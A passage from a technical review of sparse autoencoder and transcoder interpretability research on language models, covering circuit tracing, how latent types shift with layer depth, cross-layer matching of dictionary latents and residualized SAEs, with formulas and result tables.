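Each dictionary has 24,576 latents and took 20 hours to train on one GPU, or 960 GPU-hours for the set. Together they have about 1.8 billion parameters, roughly 15 times as many as the model, including its embeddings. The transcoders make the links through MLPs constant, and the attention-output SAEs decompose the attention heads' output. Ge and colleagues explain important attention scores separately, as sums over pairs of latents.

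One of their examples uses a text that mentions "WebM" and later reaches "Web" again. An attention latent in layer 5 activates there and promotes "M". Tracing it backwards gives the following account:

- **What the head copied.** A transcoder latent at the first "M" supplies 35% of the activation, and seven other latents supply another 33%. Most of this passes through head 5.1, an induction head.
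- **Why it attended there.** The strongest pairs combine a latent for "Web" at the current token with one for "the previous token is 'Web'" at the first "M".
- **Where that second latent came from.** Head 2.2, which attends to the previous token, produced most of it.

An attention-output dictionary with fixed attention patterns could have supplied the first part of this account, but not the second.

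The method also revealed a difference that studies of whole heads had missed. On the indirect-object task, the model uses the same heads whether the text begins "John and Mary" or "Mary and John", but the latents differ. If "Mary" comes second, the heads identify the name through a latent for names that follow "and". If it comes first, they use a latent that marks a likely main topic. This fits the evidence from Kissane and colleagues that the word "and" carries the positional signal.

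The quality of the dictionaries varies. These are the scores for layer 5, with each dictionary inserted on its own:

| Dictionary | L0 | Variance explained | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 84 | 73% | 3.19 |
| Attention-output SAE | 127 | 82% | 3.21 |
| Residual SAE before attention | 60 | 91% | 3.30 |
| Residual SAE before the MLP | 76 | 90% | 3.28 |

The transcoder explains the least variance but leaves the model with the lowest loss. However, tracing a circuit requires all 12 transcoders at once, and these scores don't show how their errors combine. Ge and colleagues leave the reconstruction errors out of their graphs because they can't interpret them, even though those errors contain information that helps the model. Each circuit is specific to the prompts they studied. The constant links suggest which connections should recur on other text, but checking this requires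 running the model on that text.

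## How do feature types change with layer depth?

Dictionary latents broadly fit the usual account of language models, in which early layers deal with tokens and short phrases, middle layers with concepts, and late layers with the choice of the next token. Latents depend on increasing amounts of context over the first half of a model, and near the end their outputs relate more closely to the next token. But the feature types overlap considerably, and latents for single words appear at almost every depth.

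Some of the evidence for this account doesn't involve dictionaries. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that delete or swap whole layers, and proposes four stages:

1. Detokenization combines neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering builds up features from the context, with little progress towards the next token.
3. Prediction ensembling turns those features into candidates for the next token.
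4. Residual sharpening removes features that would only add noise to the prediction.

### Two surveys by hand

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) published the first dictionary study to show a trend of this kind, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They trained one dictionary on the outputs of all layers of a 12-layer BERT, a model that reads text in both directions and fills in masked words. For each latent, they averaged the 1,000 largest activations at each layer and found the layer where this average was highest.

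Latents that peak early usually represent one meaning of one word. One of them responds to "left". At layer 0, the examples that activate it most strongly include both the verb and other uses, such as "left hand", but by layer 4 they all contain the verb. A classifier using only this latent's activation at layer 4 distinguishes the verb from the other uses with an F1 score of 96.5%, about as well as a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech (96.3%).

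Most latents that peak after layer 6 stand for patterns across a phrase or sentence. The table shows how many of a latent's 200 strongest examples fit its pattern at each layer, for four of the ten patterns that Yun and colleagues list:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A list of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
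| Unit conversion in brackets, as in "56 inches (140 cm)" | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| An institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |

By layer 6, eight of the ten patterns fit more than 90% of the examples. Yun and colleagues chose these latents as typical cases, so the figures don't show how common such patterns are. They also describe a third group of latents with a longer range, including one that responds to any repeated passage. These latents peak at about the same depth as the sentence patterns, so the researchers had to read examples to tell the two groups apart.

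Every layer shares one dictionary, so differences in dictionary size can't explain this trend. But BERT doesn't predict the next token, so it can't be used to test the last part of the usual account.

Kissane and colleagues saw a similar trend when they surveyed the attention heads in GPT-2 Small. For each head, they examined the ten latents with the largest share from that head. In layers 0 to 3, most latents responded to a single token or a pair of adjacent tokens, though a few tracked longer stretches of context. In layers 4 to 9, the groups of latents became increasingly abstract, from families of related verbs to phrases that give reasons or express time and distance. Layers 10 and 11 still had some complex concepts, such as counterfactuals, but the last layer mostly made grammatical adjustments and completed two-token phrases.

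The survey has no numerical measure of abstraction, and one person did all the labelling. An annotator who expects abstract latents in the middle layers may find more of them there.

### How much context a latent uses

Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, avoid labels altogether. They take texts where a latent is strongly active and compute how sensitive its activation is to a small change in the embedding of each token $t$ up to that point. If $J(t)$ is the squared length of that gradient, the latent's **nonlocality** is the entropy of the tokens' shares:

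$$p(t) = \frac{J(t)}{\sum_{t'} J(t')}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

$H$ is 0 if a single token accounts for all the sensitivity and 3 bits if eight tokens matter equally. With 64 tokens in the window, it can't exceed 6 bits.

In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, average nonlocality rises until about layers 13 to 16, then levels off. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on encyclopedia text, maths problems and code. The trend seems to come from the language model rather than the SAEs, because the same calculation on the whole residual vector, without an SAE, gives a broadly similar curve.

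Some of the rise in nonlocality may be automatic, since every attention layer gives information from distant tokens another route to the current position. Nonlocality is also an imperfect indicator of abstraction. In random pairs of one contextual and one token-level latent, the contextual one had the higher nonlocality 73 to 84% of the time.

The nonlocality of residual latents doesn't fall again in the last layers, which suggests that they don't go back to simple token patterns. A late latent can promote one word while its activation depends on the whole passage. This doesn't contradict the head survey, which covered attention outputs, but it suggests that a "syntactic" latent in the last layer may be simple only in its effect on the output.

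### Where the single-word latents are

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 364 latents in GPT-2 Small whose strongest activations nearly all come from one word, and 91% of them were in layer 0. In Gemma 2 2B, such latents were spread over more layers.

But "layer 0" means different things in the two models. The GPT-2 dictionaries come from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), where layer 0 is the residual stream before the first block and contains only the token and position embeddings. In Gemma Scope, layer 0 is the stream after the first block. A dictionary trained on embeddings has little to represent except the token's identity, so the concentration in GPT-2 Small is partly due to where Bloom's layers start.

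The count also depends heavily on the definition. Cho and colleagues counted 7,171 latents in GPT-2 Small instead of 364 when they used looser thresholds and allowed word fragments.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *ScopeSAE* (2026), a method that selects a layer for each token. The paper sorts latents into types and reports which layers the method selected on the tokens that most activate each latent. For token-level and syntactic latents, 25.5% of the selections were in layers 3 to 5, 34.4% in layers 6 to 8, and 40.1% in layers 9 to 11. The usual account predicts the opposite trend. However, this type also includes latents that the paper calls noise, and the range leaves out layers 0 to 2, where one would expect token latents to be most common. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that narrow latents disappear after the early layers.

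### Very frequent latents

Latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens show a clearer division by depth. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied these dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, with a separate test for each type:

- **Early layers.** Some latents follow the distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph, mostly before layer 10. Others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.
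- **Middle layers.** Some latents stay active over long stretches and seem to mark whatever topic is current in that particular text. When the researchers amplified one, the model often moved towards the topic that the latent had marked earlier in the same text. A language model judging the result against examples from that text was unsure in 2 to 5% of cases. With examples from other texts, it was unsure in 53 to 80%.
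- **The last layer.** In layer 25, 21 dense latents promote or suppress words that start with a particular letter. They make up a fifth of the dense latents there. Others affect how confident the model's prediction is without favouring any particular word.

These tests are more objective than reading examples, but Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and most latents in a dictionary are not dense.

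### Do later layers have more active features?

If later layers represent more features at once, a dictionary should need more active latents to reconstruct them. Bloom's residual SAEs for GPT-2 Small seem to show this. Each has about 25,000 latents:

| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Live latents | Loss with SAE (3.3 without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 99.2% | 80% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 26 | 97.0% | 86% | 3.48 |
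| 6 | 50 | 93.9% | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71 | 92.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 54 | 91.1% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 |

L0 rises steadily to 71 at layer 9 and is lower in the last two layers. (Bloom's summary gives an L0 of 5 for the first layer, but the table of results lists 12.)

The training method could produce much of this rise. Every layer had the same L1 coefficient, but the vectors get longer with depth, so the penalty has less effect on sparsity in later layers, as Bloom explains. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature shorter than 0.2 gets no activation. That cut-off is 2% of the length of a residual vector of length 10 but 0.5% of one of length 40, so the longer vector can have many more weak features above the cut-off.

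However, weaker pressure should also improve the reconstruction, but the variance explained gets worse up to layer 10. The penalty therefore can't be the whole explanation, and later activations are probably harder to describe with a dictionary of this size. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the training report for these SAEs, suggests that later layers may need larger dictionaries. The last layer is an exception, with fewer active latents than layer 9 and slightly more variance explained. It may be simpler, or a few directions may account for more of its variance.

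Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, found a similar shape in four small BERT models with a measure that depends less on the length of the vectors. They divide the usual sparse-coding loss by the sparsity coefficient and by the average size of the largest latent activation, $a_{\max}$:

$$\frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i}{\lambda\, a_{\max}}$$

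This measure equals $k$ when the reconstruction is perfect and $k$ latents are equally active. Weak latents count for less, so activations of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 8/4 = 2, while L0 would be 4. On synthetic data with a known number of active features, the measure was close to the true number up to about 20, while L0 was consistently too high.

By this measure, the embeddings were the sparsest. Sparsity fell in the layers after them and rose again in the last ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that layers detect more features with depth at first, and that the last ones keep only those needed for the prediction. The attention dictionaries for GPT-2 Small also have their lowest L0 in the first and last layers, although training targeted an L0 of about 20 in every layer. The number of active features therefore seems to rise and then partly fall with depth in small models, but the sixfold increase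 in Bloom's table does not show a sixfold increase in features.

### Language-specific latents

Languages offer a test that needs no judgement about what is abstract. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used MLP-output SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.2 1B and text in 15 languages. They worked as follows:

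1. For each latent and language, compute the share of tokens on which the latent is active.
2. Keep a latent only if, in at least one language, it is active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples.
3. Assign it to every language in which it is active at least half as often as in its top language.
4. Call it language-specific if it belongs to just one.

Out of about two million latents, 540 were language-specific, and most of them were in the middle to late layers. Latents shared by 2 to 8 languages had a similar distribution, while those shared by 9 to 15 were mostly in the early to middle layers. Language-specific latents showed a similar trend in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

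This fits the idea that a model first converts text into a form shared by many languages and later converts the result back into the language it is writing. Interventions support the second step. Suppressing a language's latents made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with little effect on other languages, and activating them shifted its output towards that language.

A latent for a single French word would never pass the 98% rule, so the 540 latents show where the model marks text as French or Thai in general, not where it stores each language's vocabulary. The latents also come from MLP dictionaries, so the residual stream may contain the information in earlier layers.

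### What a latent reads and what it writes

An **input-tracking** latent mainly responds to certain tokens in the text, and an **output-driving** latent mainly makes the model produce certain tokens. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, score latents for both behaviours. They first use the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to a latent's decoder direction, to list the 20 tokens that the direction favours most.

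The **input score** is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the **output score**, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without a strong boost to the latent. They then take the highest-ranked token on the list, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{boosted}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

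In Gemma 2's large vocabulary, a rank of 100 lowers $P$ by only 0.04%, so in practice the output score is close to the probability that the boost gives to the best token on the list.

Arad and colleagues tested 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and the layers in between scored low on both. Few individual latents scored high on both. For example, a layer-8 latent in Gemma 2 2B that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, while a layer-22 latent that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

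Two properties of the scores exaggerate this shift. A boost near the end of the model is more likely to have the effect that the logit lens predicts, because it passes through few later layers. The input score counts a latent as input-tracking only if the latent also writes a direction associated with the tokens that activate it. This test works in the early layers of Gemma 2 because the model uses the same matrix for input embeddings and output predictions, but it might not work in other models.

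Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid the second problem by scoring each side separately, using only weights. For token $t$ with input embedding $e_t$ and output vector $u_t$, and leaving out normalisation, a latent with encoder weights $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ gets two scores:

$$e_t^\top w_i \;\;\text{(how strongly the token activates it)}, \qquad u_t^\top d_i \;\;\text{(how strongly it promotes the token)}$$

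A latent passes on either side if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and the scores concentrate on a few tokens.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate input and output matrices, the share of latents that pass on the input side is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The share that pass on the output side starts near zero and exceeds 50% in the last layer. The two curves cross at layer 11 of 32, where both are below 1%. In Gemma 2, both measures are high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the end. Gemma 2 uses a shared matrix, so $e_t$ and $u_t$ are the same vector, and the encoder and decoder directions of these SAEs are also similar. As a result, each measure counts both kinds of latent. A researcher who used only the output measure would find almost no token latents in the early layers of Llama but many in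 those of Gemma, even though both models recognise tokens there.

Liu and Deng checked the latents' effect on the output by removing them. Removing one that had passed changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar latents that had not passed. Cho and colleagues got consistent results when they removed single-token latents. Removing one in an early layer mostly disrupted the layers that followed, while removing one in a late layer changed the output directly.

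Middle-layer latents are harder to characterise. Liu and Deng propose that many of them direct attention, because their average alignment with the next layer's queries and keys is largest in the middle of the network. This is weak evidence because the average is over all keys for a given query, so it can rise without any change in the attention weights. In a more direct test, latents with a specialised attention role appeared at every depth.

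*The Grounding Gap* (2026) gives a rough idea of when Gemma 3 4B selects its next word. The number of latents specific to the coming noun rises from about 1,500 at layer 17, halfway through the model, to 3,500 at layer 24, and then stays level. The paper acknowledges that some of these latents may have been active by chance. A higher L0 in later layers would also raise the count.

### Which trends survive the confounds

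Most of these studies use the same dictionary size at every layer, which can make features look more general in layers that represent more of them. If one layer represents 20,000 features and another 60,000, and each has a dictionary with 16,384 latents, the second dictionary has to merge or leave out more features, and it will probably lose the rare, narrow ones first. If dictionary size instead increases with depth, the number of latents of any type can rise simply because there are more latents. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), for example, used 2,688 latents in the first two layers of an eight-layer model and 4,480 in the last three, on the assumption that deeper layers contain more features.

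Unequal sparsity across layers also matters, and using the same L0 everywhere doesn't necessarily help. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that latents mix features when L0 is either too low or too high, and concludes that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. If middle layers need a higher L0 than early ones, the same setting could give clean latents in early layers and mixed ones in middle layers, and an annotator might mistake the mixtures for abstract concepts.

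Labels based on top-activating text can miss what a latent represents. In the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, one English-specific latent got an automatic description about conversational fragments, and another got one about numbers, dates and punctuation. Neither description mentions English.

The shift from reading tokens to promoting them holds up best against these objections. The weight-based scores are computed without text or labels, the ablations support them, and the shift appears in both Llama and Gemma, although the layer where it happens varies. The growth in context up to the middle layers is also fairly well supported, since it appears in the residual vectors themselves. The language result comes from dictionaries with the same size and sparsity at every layer of Llama, with activations counted over whole corpora, but it may not hold for rarer latents.

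All of this evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters. The training method can also matter more than depth. In their main test, Cho and colleagues found 46 times as many single-token latents in Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope as in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, partly because converting the Llama SAEs had changed their activations. Comparisons between layers should therefore use SAEs from a single family.

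The claim that features become syntactic again in the last layers has the least support, because it is based on one person's labels for one small model. The latents that the annotator labeled syntactic may simply promote a particular next word.

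## How much do dictionaries at successive layers repeat one another?

A latent at layer 8 may represent something the model has just computed or may copy a latent at layer 7. Dictionaries trained separately on the residual stream contain many such copies, but the estimated number depends heavily on what counts as a match. Under a strict criterion, fewer than half of the latents at each layer of GPT-2 Small have a near-identical counterpart in the next layer, and only about a fifth do in the later layers.

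### Why neighbouring layers look alike

Each block adds to the residual stream and usually leaves most of it unchanged. Suppose the residual vector at some layer has length 10 and the next block adds a perpendicular vector of length 2. The cosine similarity between the residual vectors before and after the block is then 10/√104 ≈ 0.98.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map predicts one layer's vectors from those of the layer before. With both sets of vectors centred and scaled to the same total size, $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$, their score is

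$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y} \rVert_2^2$$

which is the share of the later layer's variance that the best linear map explains. It was close to 0.99 in GPT, Llama, OPT and other models. The score fell considerably when they looked only at what each block had added, so much of the linearity comes from the part of the vector that the block leaves alone.

A residual-stream dictionary has to reconstruct the whole vector, including features that dictionaries at neighbouring layers also represent. If a feature enters the stream in block 2 of a 12-block model and no later block erases it, up to 11 dictionaries each need a latent for it. But a linear map can rotate directions, so a score of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that two dictionaries contain the same ones. Checking that requires matching individual latents.

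### Three ways to match latents

Comparing decoder directions by cosine similarity takes the least compute because it needs only the weights. However, it doesn't show whether two latents activate on the same tokens, and it fails if the model gradually rotates a feature's direction across layers. Both dictionaries must also reconstruct vectors in the same space. This rules out comparing Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with its residual-stream dictionaries, because the attention dictionaries reconstruct $z$, which has 2,048 entries, while the residual stream has 2,304.

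Another method runs the model on text and records which latents activate together. Unlike decoder similarity, this measures when latents activate, but it takes far more computation, and a rare latent may activate too few times for a reliable estimate. Two latents can also activate together for unrelated reasons.

Permutation matching pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one latent in the other, choosing all the pairs together to minimize the total distance between partners. It has no good way to handle a latent that splits into two at the next layer or has no counterpart there.

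### Co-activation in GPT-2 Small

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used Bloom's residual dictionaries. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and compared every latent with every latent in the next layer, about 6 billion pairs in total, on four measures:

- Pearson correlation between the two activations;
- Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is;
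- sufficiency, how often the later latent is active when the earlier one is;
- necessity, how often the earlier latent is active when the later one is.

For example, suppose a latent for the word "evidence" is active on 100 of 100,000 tokens, and a latent in the next layer is active with equal strength on only the 50 of those that concern court cases. Necessity is 1, sufficiency and Jaccard similarity are both 0.5, and the correlation is about 0.71. Balcells and colleagues found a similar real case, in which a layer-2 latent responds to "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific text and a related layer-4 latent responds only to court evidence.

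A latent counts as passing through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer is at least 0.95. A latent with no such match in the next layer disappears, and one with no such match in the previous layer appears. More than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. One persistent latent responds to the word "panic" and has close counterparts in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between successive layers.

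They chose the 0.95 threshold by reading descriptions of random pairs and judging whether the two meanings seemed equivalent. The threshold is very strict. If the later "evidence" latent were active on 90 of the 100 tokens instead of 50, the correlation would be 0.949, and the method would still count one latent as disappearing and another as appearing. Many pairs below the threshold are clearly related, such as a layer-8 latent for long number sequences and a layer-9 latent for phone numbers, which have a correlation of 0.82. The share of latents that persist in some form is therefore probably well above the share counted as passing through.

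Some latents that first appear at a later layer seem to combine earlier ones. For example, a layer-2 latent for Estonia is almost never active unless two layer-1 latents are also active, one for places in the Baltic region and the other for place names, especially Estonian ones. Both layer-1 latents have a necessity of at least 0.999, so the Estonia latent resembles a logical AND of the two.

A latent could also seem to disappear because the next dictionary failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues tested this by projecting the next layer's reconstruction error onto the missing latent's direction. A feature that was still in the stream but absent from the dictionary should show up in the error, and they saw no sign of this. They conclude that these features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged. But the next dictionary may reconstruct the same direction from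 several other latents, which would leave nothing in the error even if the feature hadn't changed. Projecting the next layer's full activation onto the old direction would help distinguish these cases.

Setting an earlier latent to zero and measuring the change in its matched later latent tests whether the two are causally related. More similar pairs showed larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak. It may be weak partly because another earlier latent can keep the later one active when the first is set to zero.

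### Permutation matching in Gemma 2 2B

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched Gemma Scope dictionaries by their weights alone. For decoder directions $d_i$ at one layer and $d'_j$ at another, they look for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert d_i - d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert_2^2$$

and they add similar terms for the encoder weights and biases.

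The raw directions have similar lengths, although activations grow with depth. Balagansky and colleagues found that the JumpReLU thresholds reflect this growth, so they multiplied each decoder direction by its latent's threshold $\theta_i$ and divided the encoder weights by the same number. This doesn't change the dictionary's output, but it makes the distances depend on scale as well as angle. For two latents with the same direction, the squared distance is 0.04 if their thresholds are 2 and 2.2, and 16 if they are 2 and 6. The adjustment improved the matches.

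A language model then compared the descriptions of matched latents. When matching started from layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity in meaning declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. But up to around layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning.

Very uneven sparsity in the early layers' dictionaries makes it hard to tell whether features there persist. The L0s are 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125 in the first five layers, compared with 68 to 83 in nearly all the rest. When Balagansky and colleagues chose dictionaries with more similar L0s, the matches predicted the next layer's activations better. They also suggest that early latents may have several meanings each, which would make their descriptions harder to compare.

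In another test, they encoded the activation at one layer, reordered the latents according to the matching, and decoded them with the next layer's dictionary, skipping the block in between. From layer 10 onwards, this did little harm to the model's predictions. But using the earlier layer's reconstruction as the next layer's activation worked at least as well. So although the test is good evidence that a block changes the stream only slightly, it does little to confirm that the matching found the right pairs.

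In the two studies, matches become rarer in the later layers of GPT-2 Small but more common in those of Gemma 2 2B. The studies use different models and matching criteria, but uneven sparsity could also explain both trends, since L0 varies with depth in Bloom's dictionaries too. It's too early to say at what depth dictionaries repeat one another most.

### Carried over, changed or new

Matching a residual latent only to the previous residual dictionary shows whether it is new, but not where it came from. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, also compare it with the dictionaries for the same layer's MLP output and attention output. They take the highest cosine similarity in each dictionary and interpret the results as follows:

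| Similarity to previous residual latents | Similarity to MLP or attention latents | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | High | Already present, then processed by the sublayer |
| Low | High | Newly created by the sublayer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

This method lets several latents share a predecessor, so it can handle a feature that splits. It also did better than permutation matching when Laptev and colleagues used each to predict layer 15 activations from layer 14 latents.

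The cut-off between "high" and "low" similarity varies by layer, and some cases are hard to classify. One particle-physics latent at layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP latent about datasets and 0.30 to an earlier residual latent about dark matter. Laptev and colleagues call it "processed", but it could equally be called new. For the next nine layers it has close residual predecessors, and at layer 17 an MLP latent about gauge theories seems to change it again.

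Laptev and colleagues next checked which of the matched predecessors were active at the same time as the residual latent, on 5,000 tokens of web text, stories, mathematics and code. The largest group of latents had no active predecessor, though some of these cases may be matching errors or sporadic activations. Layers 0 to 5 had many such latents, and many others whose only active predecessor was in the previous residual dictionary. The share carried over from the previous layer rose from about layer 16, and the share coming only from the MLP fell after layer 18, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features. Llama Scope dictionaries gave a broadly similar pattern over depth, but with many more latents from attention. Laptev and colleagues suspect that the attention dictionaries they trained for Gemma weren't good enough.

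A latent's origin can also depend on the token. The same latent may come from attention alone in one sentence and from both attention and the previous layer in another, so giving each latent a single origin label is a simplification.

Interventions partly support the matches. Removing the closest predecessor switched off the later latent much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. If a latent had predecessors at several sites, switching it off usually required removing all of them. In many cases the latent stayed active even then, so it must have had causes that cosine similarity missed.

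### Unmatched latents and missed causes

A latent may have no match in another layer's dictionary only because of randomness in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B with different random seeds. Dictionaries with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. Dictionaries at two layers could therefore share just 30% of their latents even if nothing had changed between the layers. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than those trained with TopK, so the problem may be milder for Bloom's dictionaries, which used L1.

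None of the three studies of layers includes the obvious control of matching two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different seeds. Only the difference between that match and the match between neighbouring layers, measured in the same way, would be evidence of change in the model.

Counting matching latents may also exaggerate how much changes between layers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents which recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that don't recur have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. They often describe the same low-dimensional part of the activation, which each training run divides up differently. Two layers could therefore have few matching latents and still represent much the same information.

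Matching latents by direction is also a poor way to find causes. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, found 262,735 triples between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M in which an earlier residual latent and an MLP latent together predict a later residual latent. In 38,125 of these triples, removing the MLP latent changed the later latent by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88% of these 38,125, the later latent had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to both of the others.

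High similarity to the MLP latent still helped predict a strong effect. Of the triples with a similarity of at least 0.7, 70% had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% overall. The 88% is also partly due to the counting method, because a latent can appear in many triples but have very few neighbours that point in nearly the same direction. In Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 54%, though Droste and colleagues tested only their 30,000 highest-ranked triples. Cosine similarity therefore seems adequate for finding copies, but it will miss many of the latents that cause a new one to appear.

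### Training only on what an earlier layer doesn't predict

One response to repetition is to share a dictionary across layers, as in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) and *Group-SAE* (2024). *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps one dictionary per layer and removes the predictable part of each dictionary's training data. The name stands for "residualized sparse autoencoder".

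Let $h_m$ be the residual-stream vector at the $m$-th layer they select. They first fit an affine map, meaning a matrix $A_m$ and a constant vector $c_m$, that predicts the next selected layer as well as possible:

$$h_{m+1} \approx A_m h_m + c_m$$

Then they train the next dictionary on the remainder:

$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m)$$

The first selected layer has no predecessor, so its dictionary trains on the activations themselves, minus their mean. To reconstruct a later layer, they add the dictionary's output $\hat{r}_{m+1}$ to the prediction from the previous reconstruction:

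$$\hat{h}_{m+1} = A_m \hat{h}_m + c_m + \hat{r}_{m+1}$$

If $A_m$ were the identity matrix and $c_m$ were zero, the remainder would be the sum of all attention and MLP outputs between the two layers. The fitted map also removes some of what those blocks computed. For example, if the blocks always make the "this passage is in French" direction 50% stronger, the map multiplies that direction by 1.5, and nothing about French is left in the remainder. A ReSAE latent therefore represents something that the earlier layer doesn't linearly predict.

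Poduval and colleagues trained dictionaries with 65,536 latents on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. They used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token, $k$, instead of the exact number for each token. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, $k$ = 40 to 320 | 0.823–0.902 | 0.780–0.864 |
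| Average similarity to the closest other direction, $k$ = 80 | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Probing accuracy with five latents, $k$ = 40 | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Spurious-cue removal, $k$ = 160 | 0.035 | −0.022 |

The lower explained variance is expected because a ReSAE trains on the part that is hardest to predict. Its directions were less redundant at every $k$, but the ordinary dictionaries weren't full of near-duplicates by this measure either. An average of 0.222 means that at most about a third of the directions can have a neighbour with a similarity of 0.7 or more. The selected layers are six blocks apart, so dictionaries for adjacent layers might overlap more.

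The feature-level results are mixed. The advantage in probing almost disappeared by $k$ = 320, and ordinary dictionaries were usually better at removing a spurious cue while preserving the useful signal.

### Replacing four layers at once

Poduval and colleagues also replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions. In one version, each dictionary received the activation from an unmodified run of the model. ReSAEs gave the lower prediction loss at every $k$. At $k$ = 320 their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

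This comparison probably favors ReSAEs. If the replacement covers every token position, everything after layer 18 depends only on the vector written at layer 18. An ordinary dictionary writes that vector with about $k$ active latents, but the ReSAE formula sums contributions from all four dictionaries, or about $4k$ latents. Comparing ReSAEs at $k$ = 40 with an ordinary layer-18 dictionary at $k$ = 160 would be fairer.

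The second version is sequential, so each dictionary receives what the model computes after the earlier replacements. Here ordinary SAEs did better at low $k$, but ReSAEs did better at $k$ = 160 and 320.

Errors build up in sequential replacement because each dictionary trained on clean activations but now receives altered ones. Let $e_m$ be the error in the vector written at one selected layer, and let $J_m$ describe how the next few blocks respond to small changes. For small errors, the input at the next selected layer is approximately

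$$h_{m+1} + J_m e_m$$

An ordinary dictionary tries to reconstruct all of this, including the error. The unfamiliar input may also activate the wrong latents, which adds a new error for the following layer to deal with. A ReSAE first subtracts the prediction from the vector that the previous step wrote, so its input is approximately

$$r_{m+1} + (J_m - A_m)\,e_m$$

If the blocks transmit the error roughly as the affine map predicts, most of it cancels. It probably won't cancel completely, because the map was learned from ordinary text, and reconstruction errors may point in unusual directions. At low $k$, the dictionary also has too few active latents to represent the remainder, and the affine map can't restore what the dictionary leaves out. Poduval and colleagues give this as the reason ordinary SAEs do better at low $k$.

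To measure how the replacements interact, they compare the damage from replacing a set of layers $S$ together with the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone. Writing $\Delta_S$ for the rise in loss, they define **overinteraction** as

$$\text{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

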